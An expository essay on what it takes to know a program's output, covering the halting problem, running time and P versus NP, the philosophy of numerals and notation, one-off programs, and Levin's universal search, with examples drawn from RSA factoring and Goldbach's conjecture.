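# What it takes to know the output of a program

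## Programs, outputs and running time

A computer program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without using judgement. Many programs finish and print something, and the instructions alone settle what that will be before anyone runs the program. A patient person could find the output by running the program and waiting, but it is a separate question whether someone who has the program in front of them already *knows* its output. This question comes up in philosophy, when people ask whether we know everything that follows from what we know, and in computer science, when they ask how much work an answer takes. Alan Turing, who helped to found the theory of computing in the 1930s, thought it a fallacy to assume that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. The computer scientist Aaronson quotes Turing's remark at the head of his essay *Why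 Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, where he argues that the amount of work needed for an answer matters to philosophy as well as to engineering, even when we already know that a computer could get the answer in principle.

### Three programs

Program A starts with 1, multiplies by 3 a total of 10^100 times (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), and prints the last digit of the result. No computer will ever run it to the end. A machine that did a billion billion multiplications a second would need 10^82 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Yet we can show in a few lines that the output is 1. When we multiply a number by 3, its last digit alone determines the last digit of the result. Starting from 1, the last digits are 3, 9, 7, 1, and then they repeat. Every fourth multiplication therefore gives a last digit of 1, and 10^100 is a multiple of 4.

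Program B takes RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits, and divides it by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. It then prints that divisor and stops. RSA-2048 comes from a series of public challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on numbers of this size being hard to factor. B certainly halts, because the number at least divides itself. It would print the smaller of the two primes. Whoever made the number started from those primes, but no one has published them. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, still listed RSA-2048 as unfactored on 1 December 2026.

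Program C goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and looks for two primes that add up to each one (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5). It prints the first even number that has no such pair, then stops. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from the eighteenth century, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Epistemic Landscape* (Prost, 2020) points out that C will search for ever if the conjecture is true.

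Nobody is known to have settled which it is. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their staff claimed to have solved other famous problems. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported in November on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about the distribution of the primes. But nobody knows how to derive Goldbach's conjecture from the Riemann hypothesis, and no comparable announcement about Goldbach seems to have appeared by early December.

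### Output and halting

The output of a program is the string of symbols it prints before it halts, so a program that never halts has no output. Programs A and B both halt, so "the output of A" and "the output of B" each refer to exactly one string, but "the output of C" may refer to nothing because C may never halt.

A tool that could determine whether any given program halts would be very useful. Given C, it would settle Goldbach's conjecture without a search. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. In Prost's summary, the proof centers on a machine that halts if and only if it doesn't halt.

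Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program and an input for it, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever". We can then use H as part of a new program, D. D takes the text of a program P and runs H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. D goes into an endless loop if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever".

Now we run D on its own text. D halts if H outputs "runs for ever", and runs for ever if H outputs "halts", so H is wrong either way. We assumed nothing about how H works, so every candidate for H fails on at least one program.

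The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it leaves open what we can find out about any particular one. We needed only a line of reasoning each to show that A and B halt, and someone may still settle whether C does.

If we run C and it halts, we have our answer, but if it is still running after a trillion steps, we know only that no counterexample has turned up yet. Prost describes this as the difference between "knowing that no" and "not knowing". We could also find out that a program never halts if we could calculate, from its text, a limit on how long it can run before halting. We would run the program up to the limit, and if it was still going, we would know that it never stops. But then we would have built H, which is impossible, so no program can calculate such limits for all programs.

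Running C will eventually show that Goldbach's conjecture is false, if it is, though the wait could be impractically long. But no amount of running will show that the conjecture is true. For that we need a proof about the program, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem means we can't assume that our usual axioms supply one.

### How running time grows

B is sure to halt, but knowing this doesn't help someone who wants its output. That person needs to know how long B takes to run. A program's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, such as writing or comparing a single digit, as a function of the length of its input. B has no input, but it belongs to a question family, a set of similar questions that one method should answer. This family consists of the question "what is the smallest divisor of N above 1?" for every N, and the length of each question is the number of digits in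 N.

The length of a number is very different from its size. Aaronson compares writing down a thousand-digit number with counting up to it. Each extra digit makes N ten times as large. B's method tries divisors in order and may have to go as far as the square root of N, or up to about 10^308 divisions for RSA-2048.

Running time is polynomial if some fixed power of the length n, such as n^2 or n^3, limits its growth. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes roughly n^2 steps. Running time is exponential, in the plainest sense, if each extra unit of length multiplies the work by a fixed factor, as with 2^n. At a billion steps a second the two compare as follows:

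| Length n | Time for n^2 steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | about 3 × 10^284 years |

A computer a thousand times faster can handle questions about 32 times as long in the n^2 column, but only ten units longer in the 2^n column.

Theorists generally call a polynomial method efficient and an exponential one inefficient. Aaronson considers this division convenient because it hardly depends on the details of the machine, and because a polynomial method that calls another polynomial method as a subroutine is still polynomial. He concedes that it misclassifies some methods. One that takes 1.00000001^n steps counts as exponential, although its work doubles only about every 69 million units of input length, while one that takes n^10000 steps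 counts as polynomial but is already hopeless at n = 2. He replies that real methods have rarely looked like this, and that "polynomial" has matched "fast in practice" often enough for theorists to trust it. The further claim that this division also marks the limit of what we *know* is more contentious.

Factoring is a practical example of this kind of growth. The fastest known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes very roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, if some plausible but unproved conjectures hold. This grows far more slowly than the time needed to try divisors in order, but far faster than any polynomial. In September 2026 Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Is RSA broken?* puts the work at about 30 years for a single graphics processor, spread over as many as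 2,048 of them for ten days. It estimates that RSA-2048 is some 35 billion times harder, which would take around a trillion processor-years. That figure is extrapolated from the formula and ignores practical bottlenecks such as memory, so it is meaningful only as an order of magnitude. On the site's estimates, going from the 309 digits of RSA-1024 to the 617 of RSA-2048 multiplies the work by about a billion, whereas doubling the number of digits in school multiplication multiplies the work by four.

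Nobody, then, will ever get B's output by running B. If it comes, it will come by some other route, as A's did.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Weis's post consists of little more than the challenge number, RSA-896, and its two factors. A reader can check the result by multiplying the factors, without trusting Weis or Claude. The last three digits are easy to check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. A computer can check the whole product in an instant, though finding the factors took decades of processor time.

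A checker is a fast program that decides whether a proposed answer is correct. A certificate is extra data that lets the checker confirm an answer faster than by recomputing it. Suppose someone claims to have B's output. The checker divides RSA-2048 by the proposed number, then confirms that this number and the quotient are both prime and that the proposed number is the smaller. Otherwise, B might have stopped earlier. These steps are quick because fast primality tests exist.

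That asymmetry was relevant in late November 2026, when a rumour spread that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048. The paper that Anthropic released on 30 November didn't concern RSA at all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic on AI* traced the alarm to the same research, a 283-page document on a different branch of cryptography, which had reached a workshop at MIT in mid-November. Anyone who really had the factors of the challenge number could have proved it by posting one of them, a number of roughly 300 digits. Nobody did. (This doesn't show that nobody has them, since the holder of such a secret may have good reasons to keep quiet.)

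Two primes that add up to an even number are an easily checked certificate that the number is not the counterexample C searches for. For example, 3 + 97 rules out 100. A claimed counterexample has no obvious certificate of this kind. The straightforward check subtracts each prime up to half the number and confirms that the result is never prime. This work grows exponentially with the number of digits.

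The best-known open problem in computer science is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. P is, roughly, the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. Sudoku and factoring are standard examples. The N stands for "nondeterministic", not "non-". Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P.

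Strictly, the two classes contain only yes-or-no questions, but we can find B's output by asking a series of them. We can ask whether RSA-2048 has a divisor between 2 and k, where any such divisor is a certificate for "yes", and then halve the range and ask again. About a thousand questions would determine B's output exactly. So if P equals NP, there is a polynomial-time method for B's whole question family, though the polynomial might be too large for the method to be useful.

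In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Unlike the halting problem, this is decidable, because a computer can try every string of that length and check each one. But with two possible symbols and n = 1,000, there are 2^1000 strings, far too many to check. Gödel wrote that a method needing only about n or n^2 steps could take over the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. For example, it could tell us whether there is a proof, short enough to read, that C runs for ever.

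Aaronson reports that nearly all complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ, and he finds this assumption reasonable. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. That month, Anthropic published a 70-page paper, credited to an internal Claude model, that claims to prove Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the paper claims to resolve only the algebraic problem. Proof-checking software had accepted the argument, but no human mathematician had yet checked it.

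Most people would probably say that we know A's output, don't know B's, and can't even say whether C has one.

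## Why a description of the output, or a program that prints it, is not enough

Two facts could be used to argue that we already have B's output, but neither helps someone who wants to factor RSA-2048. The first is that the phrase "the output of program B" refers to exactly one number, so anyone who understands the phrase can think and talk about that number. The second is that for every number there is a program that simply prints it, so one of these programs prints B's output almost at once.

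### Referring to a number without knowing which it is

Heylen, in *The epistemic significance of numerals*, retells an example by the philosopher Ackerman. A perfect number is one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. John hears from a mathematician that such numbers exist, but he leaves before she gives an example. He knows that one of them must be the smallest, so he believes that the smallest perfect number is perfect. But there is no particular number that he believes to be perfect until someone tells him that 6 is (1 + 2 + 3 = 6). Philosophers call a belief about a particular thing *de re*, and John has no *de re* belief about a perfect number before then.

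The description "the output of program B" puts us in roughly the same position as John when he walked away. But he could have found his number in a minute by trying 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and we can't find B's output that way.

John was missing what the philosopher Saul Kripke called a "buck-stopper", a term for a number that makes it senseless for the person who hears it to ask "but which number is that?" *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels, 2022) stresses that whether a term is a buck-stopper depends on the person. Someone in Kansas hears over the phone that people in Paris must stay two metres apart, and asks how far that is. "A little over six and a half feet" answers his question. A Parisian who was given the distance in feet would ask the same thing, and "two metres" would be the answer.

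A correct answer can still leave the asker needing to know which number it is. Vivanco (2020), in *Referential Uses of Arabic Numerals*, imagines texting a friend to ask how many customers came to her restaurant that day. If the friend texted back a long sum built from powers of (9 + 1) that works out to 765, Vivanco would still have to ask how many that was, whereas "765" would have satisfied her.

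Shapiro and colleagues quote Kripke's remark that computability provides "a procedure for knowing which number is the value of the function". If we compute the greatest common divisor of 12 and 64, we should end up knowing that it is 4. Heylen adds that, in the theory of computing, a calculation stops only when it reaches a numeral. If Program A printed "the last digit of 3 to the power 10^100", its output would be accurate but of little use.

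Kripke's posthumous chapter, *Wittgenstein, Russell, and Our Concept of the Natural Numbers*, says that decimal notation and the number words that go with it stop the buck for us, meaning that they leave us no further question about which number is meant. He thinks that a proper notation should be "structurally revelatory". Marshall (2016), in *Toward a Kripkean Concept of Number*, describes his underlying theory as the view that numbers share structural features with the systems of numerals that stand for them.

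Decimal numerals make the order of numbers easy to see. Gómez-Torrente (2020), in *Numerals, Positionality, and Reference Fixing. Reply to Vivanco*, gives the rule for ordering them. A shorter numeral comes before a longer one, and numerals of the same length are ordered by the first digit at which they differ. Anyone who knows the order of the ten digits can therefore see that 1000 comes straight after 999, or that 70,412 is larger than 70,398, without calculating anything. Humans find this much harder with long rows of strokes or long strings of 0s and 1s. Base 100 would make the numerals shorter, but we would have to remember a hundred digits. Gómez-Torrente concludes that base ten is a good compromise for creatures with our memory. He sees no reason why beings with better memories could not think about numbers using long rows of strokes.

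Ackerman counts Roman and binary numerals as buck-stoppers too, and thinks Kripke's preference for decimal is open to a charge of ethnocentrism. The charge would be serious if Kripke had claimed that base ten is best for everyone, but he claims only that it stops the buck "for us", which is all the facts about human memory support.

### A notation that hides the work

Notation matters for computers as well as for human readers. A program reads and prints strings of symbols, not numbers, so whether it answers a question about numbers depends on which number each string stands for. Shapiro pointed out that a rigged notation can make an impossible question look trivial, and Shapiro and colleagues set out his construction.

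We can try the trick on a small example first. Let X be a set of whole numbers whose only members below 9 are 3, 4 and 8. We rename all the numbers. Members of X get the even numerals in order, so we write 3 as "0", 4 as "2" and 8 as "4". Numbers outside X get the odd numerals in order, so we write 0 as "1", 1 as "3", and so on.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
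| In X? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Rigged numeral | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 4 |

To find out whether a number is in X, we look at the last digit of its rigged numeral. If the digit is even, the number is in X.

The trick also works if X is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every number, whether it belongs to X. In Shapiro's example, X is the set of code numbers of all the true statements of arithmetic. (We can give every statement a code number, for instance by numbering the symbols and joining the numbers together.) The usual proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that this set is undecidable. Yet any program that can tell odd from even can decide it when the numbers are written in the rigged notation.

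Goldbach's conjecture is a statement of arithmetic, so it has a code number, g. If we had the rigged numeral for g, we could tell from its last digit whether the conjecture is true. But to write that numeral, we must first know whether g is in X, which amounts to knowing whether the conjecture is true.

One response is to accept that "computable" always means "computable in a given notation". Membership of X would then be computable in the rigged notation but not in decimal, and the reverse would hold for evenness. Shapiro and colleagues prefer to reject the rigged notation. In 1982 Shapiro suggested that users of an acceptable notation should be able, in principle, to write the numeral for any number they have in mind and to work out which number a given numeral stands for. The rigged notation fails both conditions. But these conditions already rely on the idea of knowing which number a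 numeral stands for, which is what we wanted to explain.

His formal criterion doesn't have this problem, because it concerns only strings. A notation is acceptable exactly when the successor function is computable in it, meaning that a single program can take the numeral for any number n and print the numeral for n + 1. Decimal notation is acceptable because a program can add one to the last digit and carry where necessary. Binary numerals, Roman numerals and rows of strokes are acceptable too.

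The rigged notation fails because no program can always find the next rigged numeral. If one could, we could start from the rigged numeral for 0 and run the program k times to get the rigged numeral for k. Its last digit would show whether k is in X. We would then have a method for deciding whether any given number is in X, and no such method exists. In the small example, the program would have to go from "5" to "0" and from "2" to "7", and only someone who already knew X could tell where these jumps occur.

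Shapiro and colleagues justify the successor function's special role by appealing to what we do with numerals. To count a collection, we recite numerals in order while pointing at things, so we need to know which numeral comes next. We need the same ability to say that someone is sixth in a queue. In the standard axioms for arithmetic, the natural numbers are exactly what we get by starting from zero and repeatedly adding one. Anyone who can always find the next numeral can also read any numeral, by counting up from zero until it appears.

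Heylen doubts that this is enough to make a numeral a buck-stopper. We could write one, two and three as 0 + 1, 0 + 1 + 1 and 0 + 1 + 1 + 1. Or we could start from 0 × 0 and wrap each numeral in a further multiplication and addition to get the next. In both notations the next numeral is always easy to write, yet hardly anyone would accept such a string as the final answer to "how many?"

### Numerals that nobody can take in

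Even in respectable notations, readers can tell which number is written only up to a certain size. A row of strokes is fine for numbers below about five, but most people who saw 24 strokes would want to know what number that was. Shapiro and colleagues note that writing the fourth power of 52 this way would take 7,311,616 strokes. In Roman numerals it would begin with 7,311 M's. Logicians often write a number by repeating a symbol for "successor of" in front of zero. According to Heylen, 92,648 takes up tens of pages in that notation.

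Decimal notation lets us grasp larger numbers directly, but only up to a point. The philosopher Tyler Burge remarks that we have to calculate or group digits before we can grasp which number a 37-figure numeral names. Avogadro's number, for example, is about 602214090000000000000000. Commas help a little, and 6.0221409 × 10^23 helps more. But scientific notation is shorter here only because most of the digits are zeros. If we multiply two 60-digit primes, all 119 or 120 digits of the product matter, and Shapiro and colleagues think that nothing we could write for such a number would stop the buck.

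Some values are too large to write out. The Ackermann function takes two inputs and has a short definition, but it grows extremely fast. As far as anyone can tell, the universe doesn't contain enough material to write out its value when both inputs are 5.

Shapiro and colleagues handle these cases by setting human limits aside. Since the 1930s, the theory of computing has dealt with idealised people who never die, make mistakes or run out of paper. Euclid similarly allowed us to draw a straight line between any two points, however far apart. An idealised reader of a row of a trillion strokes would not need to ask which number it stands for, because it stands for the number of strokes.

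This is a reasonable answer if we want to know what can be computed at all, but it doesn't carry over well to knowledge. Someone with unlimited time who hears the phrase "the output of program B" can run B and write down the number. For that person the phrase is almost as good as the numeral, whereas for us the difference between them is the whole problem. (Philosophers disagree about how much such idealised agents can tell us about knowledge.)

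The obvious way to adapt Shapiro's criterion to a reader with limited time is to require a program that finds the next numeral in polynomial time. Rows of strokes meet this requirement, since we only have to add a stroke. But the row for a 100-digit number would contain more strokes than there are atoms in the observable universe. So we must also require that the length of a numeral grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of decimal digits.

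Even that isn't enough, and we can see why if we borrow a notation from cryptography. We write 0 as "1". To get each further numeral, we double the last one, and subtract 11 if the result is more than 11. The numerals for 0 to 9 are then 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. They are short, and the next one is always easy to find. But the natural way to read "3" is to count up from the beginning until we reach it, which shows that it stands for 8. Now suppose that we replace 11 with a suitable prime of 600 digits, and 2 with a suitable multiplier. We could never finish counting, and no feasible way to read these numerals on an ordinary computer is publicly known. Cryptographers call this the discrete logarithm problem, and some widely used forms of encryption depend on its difficulty. (One prime provides only a limited supply of numerals, but we could move on to a larger prime whenever they ran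 out.)

An immortal reader can always count, so she only needs to be able to find the next numeral. We need to read and write numerals quickly, so a feasible version of the repair would require short numerals and fast programs that translate them to and from decimal. Decimal has no special status here. Fast programs already translate between decimal, binary and hexadecimal, so we would accept the same notations if we started from binary or hexadecimal instead.

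The product of two 60-digit primes has an acceptable numeral by this standard. A computer can quickly compare it with other numbers, add to it or divide it, even though nobody can take it in at a glance. Shapiro and colleagues may still be right that a person looking at the page could sensibly ask which number it was. But it seems too strict to say that we must be able to answer that question in order to know an output, because then nobody would know B's output even after someone had published all 300 or so of its digits.

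Quine pointed out that what counts as knowing who someone is depends on our interests. We may have a name and want the face, or the reverse. Numbers are similar. Someone who wants to factor RSA-2048 needs digits that a division program can read, but someone who only wants to know whether B's output is odd needs no digits, because RSA-2048 is odd and so are all its divisors. The answer has to be in a form that the person can use for their purpose.

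### One of these programs is correct

Even if we insist on a numeral, we can argue that B's output is easy to get, because there is certainly a program that consists of a single instruction to print that numeral. This is a one-off program, which prints one fixed answer without working it out. It runs only for as long as it takes to print 300 or so digits.

Someone can have a program that prints the correct answer to a yes-or-no question without knowing the answer. Suppose the question is whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. One of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" prints the correct answer immediately, so anyone who writes down both has a very fast program that answers the question. But she learns nothing about the conjecture by doing this, because she has no reason to trust one program over the other.

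Computer scientists try to avoid this problem by asking for a program that answers a whole family of questions, which helps but doesn't remove it. If the family is finite, there is a program that contains a table of all the correct answers, whether or not anyone can work them out. The same problem arises with an infinite family in a classic example about the decimals of pi.

For each number n, we ask whether the decimals of pi contain at least n sevens in a row. Let f(n) be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Two sevens in a row first turn up at the 559th and 560th decimals, so f(2) = 1. The obvious method is to work out decimals until a long enough run appears, but like program C it may search for ever. It may therefore seem that f is not computable. But there are only two possibilities:

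- The decimals contain runs of sevens of every length. Then f(n) = 1 for every n, and the program that always prints 1 is correct.
- There is a longest run, of length k. Then the correct program prints 1 if n is at most k, and 0 if n is larger.

In both cases a simple program computes f, and it needs little more time than it takes to read n. So f is computable, whatever is true of pi. But we don't know which program computes it. The candidates are the program that always prints 1 and one other program for each k. If we compute more decimals and find a longer run, we can rule out some smaller values of k, but infinitely many candidates always remain. Most mathematicians expect it to be the program that always prints 1, because the decimals of pi have looked random in every test so far. However, nobody has proved even that 7 appears infinitely often.

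The argument that the function is computable depends on asking about *at least* n sevens. If we asked instead about runs of exactly n sevens, with a different digit on either side, there might be runs of five and of seven but none of six. For all we know, the answers could then follow a complicated pattern, and we could no longer list a few simple shapes that the function must take.

Some mathematicians would reject the argument about f as well. L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, used unsolved questions about the decimals of pi to attack the assumption that every statement is either true or false. On his view, we can't claim that a program for f exists until we can produce one. Accepting this view would remove the puzzle, but we would also have to give up a good deal of ordinary mathematics. A less drastic option is to accept that f is computable but deny that this has much to do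 with what anyone knows.

### Fast methods that nobody can write down

The situation in the question about pi also arises in the ordinary work of mathematicians who study networks, which they call graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. We get a minor of a graph by deleting points or lines, or by shrinking a line until its two ends merge. Some properties survive all of these changes. For instance, if we can draw a graph on paper without any lines crossing, we can do the same with each of its minors.

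Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved, in a long series of papers that began in 1983, that every property of this kind has a finite list of forbidden graphs. A graph has the property exactly when none of the forbidden graphs is a minor of it. For the property of being drawable without crossings, the list contains two graphs. One has five points, with a line between every two. The other has two groups of three points, with a line from each point to every point in the other group.

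Robertson and Seymour also found a way to test whether a fixed graph is a minor of a larger one. If the larger graph has n points, the running time grows no faster than n^3. A program can find out whether a graph has the property by testing for each of the forbidden graphs in turn. The list is finite and never changes, so the total time still grows no faster than n^3. So a polynomial-time method exists for every property that passes from graphs to their minors.

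But the proof doesn't produce the list, and in many cases nobody knows what is on it. Michael Fellows and Michael Langston pointed out one such case in the 1980s. Suppose we build a graph out of string. In some graphs, at least one closed loop is knotted however we arrange the string. The property of having a knot-free arrangement passes to minors, so a method that tests for it in about n^3 steps must exist. At the time, nobody knew of any method, however slow. Mathematicians have since found more than 200 of the forbidden graphs, but they haven't shown that there are no others. Fellows and Langston also proved that no general procedure can work out the list of forbidden graphs from a program that tests for the property.

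An incomplete list can still be used to show that a graph has no knot-free arrangement, if a program finds one of the known forbidden graphs as a minor. If it finds none, the question stays open, because the graph might contain a forbidden one that nobody has discovered. A complete list might not be much more practical, because the constant factor multiplying n^3 in the running time of Robertson and Seymour's original test is far too large for any computer.

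We could, in principle, write a program for every finite list of graphs, one after another, and we would eventually write the correct one. We would then have a polynomial-time method without knowing it. To get knowledge from a program, we must also be able to recognise it as the right one.

One-off programs can still be useful, because we can sometimes tell which one is right. For A, an argument about last digits shows that "Print 1" is right. If someone gave us a one-off program for B, we could run it and pass the result to a checker. For Goldbach's conjecture, we have both candidate programs but no proof of which is right.

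Even a program we have and trust may not give us a usable answer. Shapiro and colleagues discuss using programs as names for numbers with infinitely many decimals, where each program prints its number's decimals one by one. Suppose one program has printed 0.333 so far and another has printed 2.666, and we want the first digit of the sum. As long as each pair of decimals adds up to 9, we can't tell whether it is 2 or 3. If the first pair to break the pattern adds up to 10 or more, the sum begins with 3, and if it adds up to 8 or less, the sum begins with 2. No program can tell in every case whether the pattern will ever break, so we can't always add two numbers named this way.

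Program B is a simpler case. We have its text, and we know it is the right program because B's output is by definition whatever B prints. We still can't write down a factor of RSA-2048, because B would take too long to reach one.

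## Universal search: a method that finds any checkable answer eventually

Nobody can wait for program B to finish, but B's output has a fast checker, so we could look for the output in other ways and check each candidate. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, studied this kind of search in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956). He calls a problem well-defined if some test confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. The test is a program, so solving a well-defined problem means running a program backwards. We know the program and the result we want, and we look for an input that gives that result. To factor RSA-2048, for example, we take the program that multiplies two numbers and look for two numbers above 1 that make it print RSA-2048.

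McCarthy's simplest method tries every possible input in turn. Some inputs may send the program into an endless loop, so the method runs the program for a few steps on each input, moves on, and comes back later to run it for longer. This is certain to find a solution if one exists. If there is none, the search runs forever, as program C does if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The search is unbounded, meaning that nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

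McCarthy called the procedure extremely inefficient and compared it to looking for a proof by reading all possible essays in English. There are about 10^429 ways to fill just 300 characters with letters and spaces. He suggested trying the outputs of programs that receive the problem as input, because a good method would use the data. He also saw that no machine could be the fastest on every problem, because some simple machines just guess a constant, and nothing beats such a machine when its constant is the solution. These machines are one-off programs, like the one that prints B's output.

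The search that Gödel (1956) described in his letter to von Neumann always ends, because it covers only proofs of at most n symbols. He proposed choosing n so large that, if the machine found no proof, a mathematician would have no reason to keep thinking about the problem. He thought a method needing only about n or n^2 steps might well exist. Such a method would cut the number of trials from N to about log N or (log N)^2, and mathematicians already knew of reductions that large. For instance, they could tell whether any square number leaves a given remainder when divided by a given prime, without trying the squares one by one.

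Gödel also wondered how hard it is to tell whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena answered that in 2002 with a polynomial-time method. Gödel's question about proofs is still open, and a polynomial-time method for it would mean that P equals NP. The letter had little influence at the time because hardly anyone knew of it. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, dates its rediscovery to around 1989 and says we can see it as the first formulation of the P versus NP question.

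### Levin's procedure

Leonid Levin, a former student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, published a two-page note called *Universal Sequential Search Problems* in 1973. In it he considers problems of the form "given x, find a y that passes a certain fast test", where y is not much longer than x. One of its theorems states that every such problem has a method whose running time is the best possible, apart from a constant factor and an added amount that is polynomial in the length of x.

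The note doesn't describe the method. In *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, Trakhtenbrot (1984) recalls that he and his colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned what it was, so Sazonov published his own in 1980. The version below comes from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi and is summarised in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002). It works in phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

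1. In phase i, take every program whose length l is at most i bits, and run it on the question for 2^(i−l) steps.
2. Whenever a program prints something, pass it to the checker. The time this takes counts towards the program's steps.
3. If the checker accepts, print the answer and stop. Otherwise go on to the next phase, where every program starts again with twice as many steps.

Short programs start early and always have more time than long ones:

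| Phase | Steps for a 3-bit program | Steps for a 5-bit program | Steps for an 8-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 512 | 128 | 16 |

Suppose a program of length l takes t steps to find an answer and have the checker accept it. It succeeds in the first phase i where 2^(i−l) is at least t, or equivalently where 2^i is at least 2^l·t. Since 2^i doubles with each phase, it is less than 2·2^l·t in that phase.

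We also need to know how many steps a phase takes. We write the programs in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. If we produce bits by tossing a fair coin, the chance that they begin with a particular program of length l is 2^−l. They can't begin with two different programs, so these chances add up to at most 1. In phase i, each program's allowance is 2^i multiplied by its chance, so the phase takes at most 2^i steps. All the earlier phases together take fewer than 2^i steps. The search therefore ends in fewer than 4·2^l·t steps, if we ignore the work of switching between programs.

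Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of the theory of program length, worked through the same argument in his notes, *LevinSearch79* (1979), and gave the limit as 2·2^l·t. He counts the earlier phases but doesn't allow for the last phase being up to twice as long as necessary.

The factor 2^l decides whether the method is of any use. Here are two programs that both take 1,000 steps, on a computer that does a billion steps a second:

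| Length of program | 2^l·t | Limit on the search, with the factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | about 10^12 steps | 72 minutes |
| 100 bits | about 10^33 steps | 1.6 × 10^17 years |

The second search could take about 12 million times the age of the universe to find a program that runs in a millionth of a second. 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of ordinary text. A computer a billion times faster would let us search for programs 30 bits longer in the same time.

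The factor 2^l is still a constant, because the length of the program doesn't change when the questions get longer. This is how Levin avoids McCarthy's objection. A program written for a single question may be unbeatable on that question, but it has to contain the answer, so the search reaches it late if the answer is long.

The smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 has about 1,024 binary digits, so a one-off program that prints it needs at least about that many bits, unless the prime happens to have a shorter description. Universal search would reach this program after more than 10^308 steps, which is no better than running B. A fast factoring program of 10,000 bits, if one exists, would make no difference for RSA-2048, because the search would reach the one-off program first. The fast program would start to matter only for numbers whose factors are longer than about 10,000 bits. Levin's theorem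 can therefore be true of the question family without helping us answer the particular question we started with.

Li and Vitányi also describe a simpler schedule, in which program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on. They thought this schedule would do worse for programs far down the list. Hutter replies that it can be slower only by a constant factor, because the phase method is one of the programs on the list.

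### Program length plus the logarithm of running time

The base-2 logarithm of 2^l·t is l + log t, where l is a program's length in bits and t is its running time. Levin's complexity of a string, written Kt, is the smallest value of this sum for any program that prints the string. Adding one bit to the length raises the sum by 1, and so does doubling the running time. A 30-bit program that takes 1,000 steps gives a value of about 40, and a 100-bit program with the same running time gives about 110.

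The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, however long that program takes. Kt is a variant that also counts running time. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, says that the original definition makes complexity theorists cringe, since a short program is useless if it needs the life of the universe to finish. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, because some shorter program that is still running might print the string later. But we can always compute Kt, at least in principle, because the program that simply prints the string gives a first value, and only finitely many combinations of length and running time could improve on it.

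For example, if we supply RSA-2048 as input, the rest of B might fit into a few hundred bits, but the logarithm of its running time adds more than 1,000. The one-off program runs in negligible time but has more than 1,000 bits. Neither program gives B's output a value much below 1,000, although B looks like a concise description of it. A short, fast factoring program would give a much lower value.

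In his later paper Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, describes universal search as a change in the order of the candidates. Plain enumeration goes through possible answers in order of length, whereas universal search goes through them in order of Kt, measured with the question as input. According to Fortnow, Levin calls 2^Kt the "age" of a string, and it is roughly the number of steps that universal search takes to reach it. (One account of what a machine knows without having stated it, called L-knowledge, uses the same measure.)

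### Questions without a fast checker

Universal search prints a vast number of wrong answers before it prints a right one. By the time it prints B's output, it will have printed nearly every shorter string, and without a checker we couldn't pick out the right one.

Most long computations have nothing like B's checker. Suppose a program starts with a 100-digit number, scrambles the digits by some complicated rule, repeats this 10^30 times, and prints the last digit of the result. We can write ten very short programs that each print a different digit, and one of them will immediately print the right answer. But unless someone finds a pattern in the rule or supplies a certificate, the obvious way to tell which one is right is to run all 10^30 rounds, which gives us the answer without the search.

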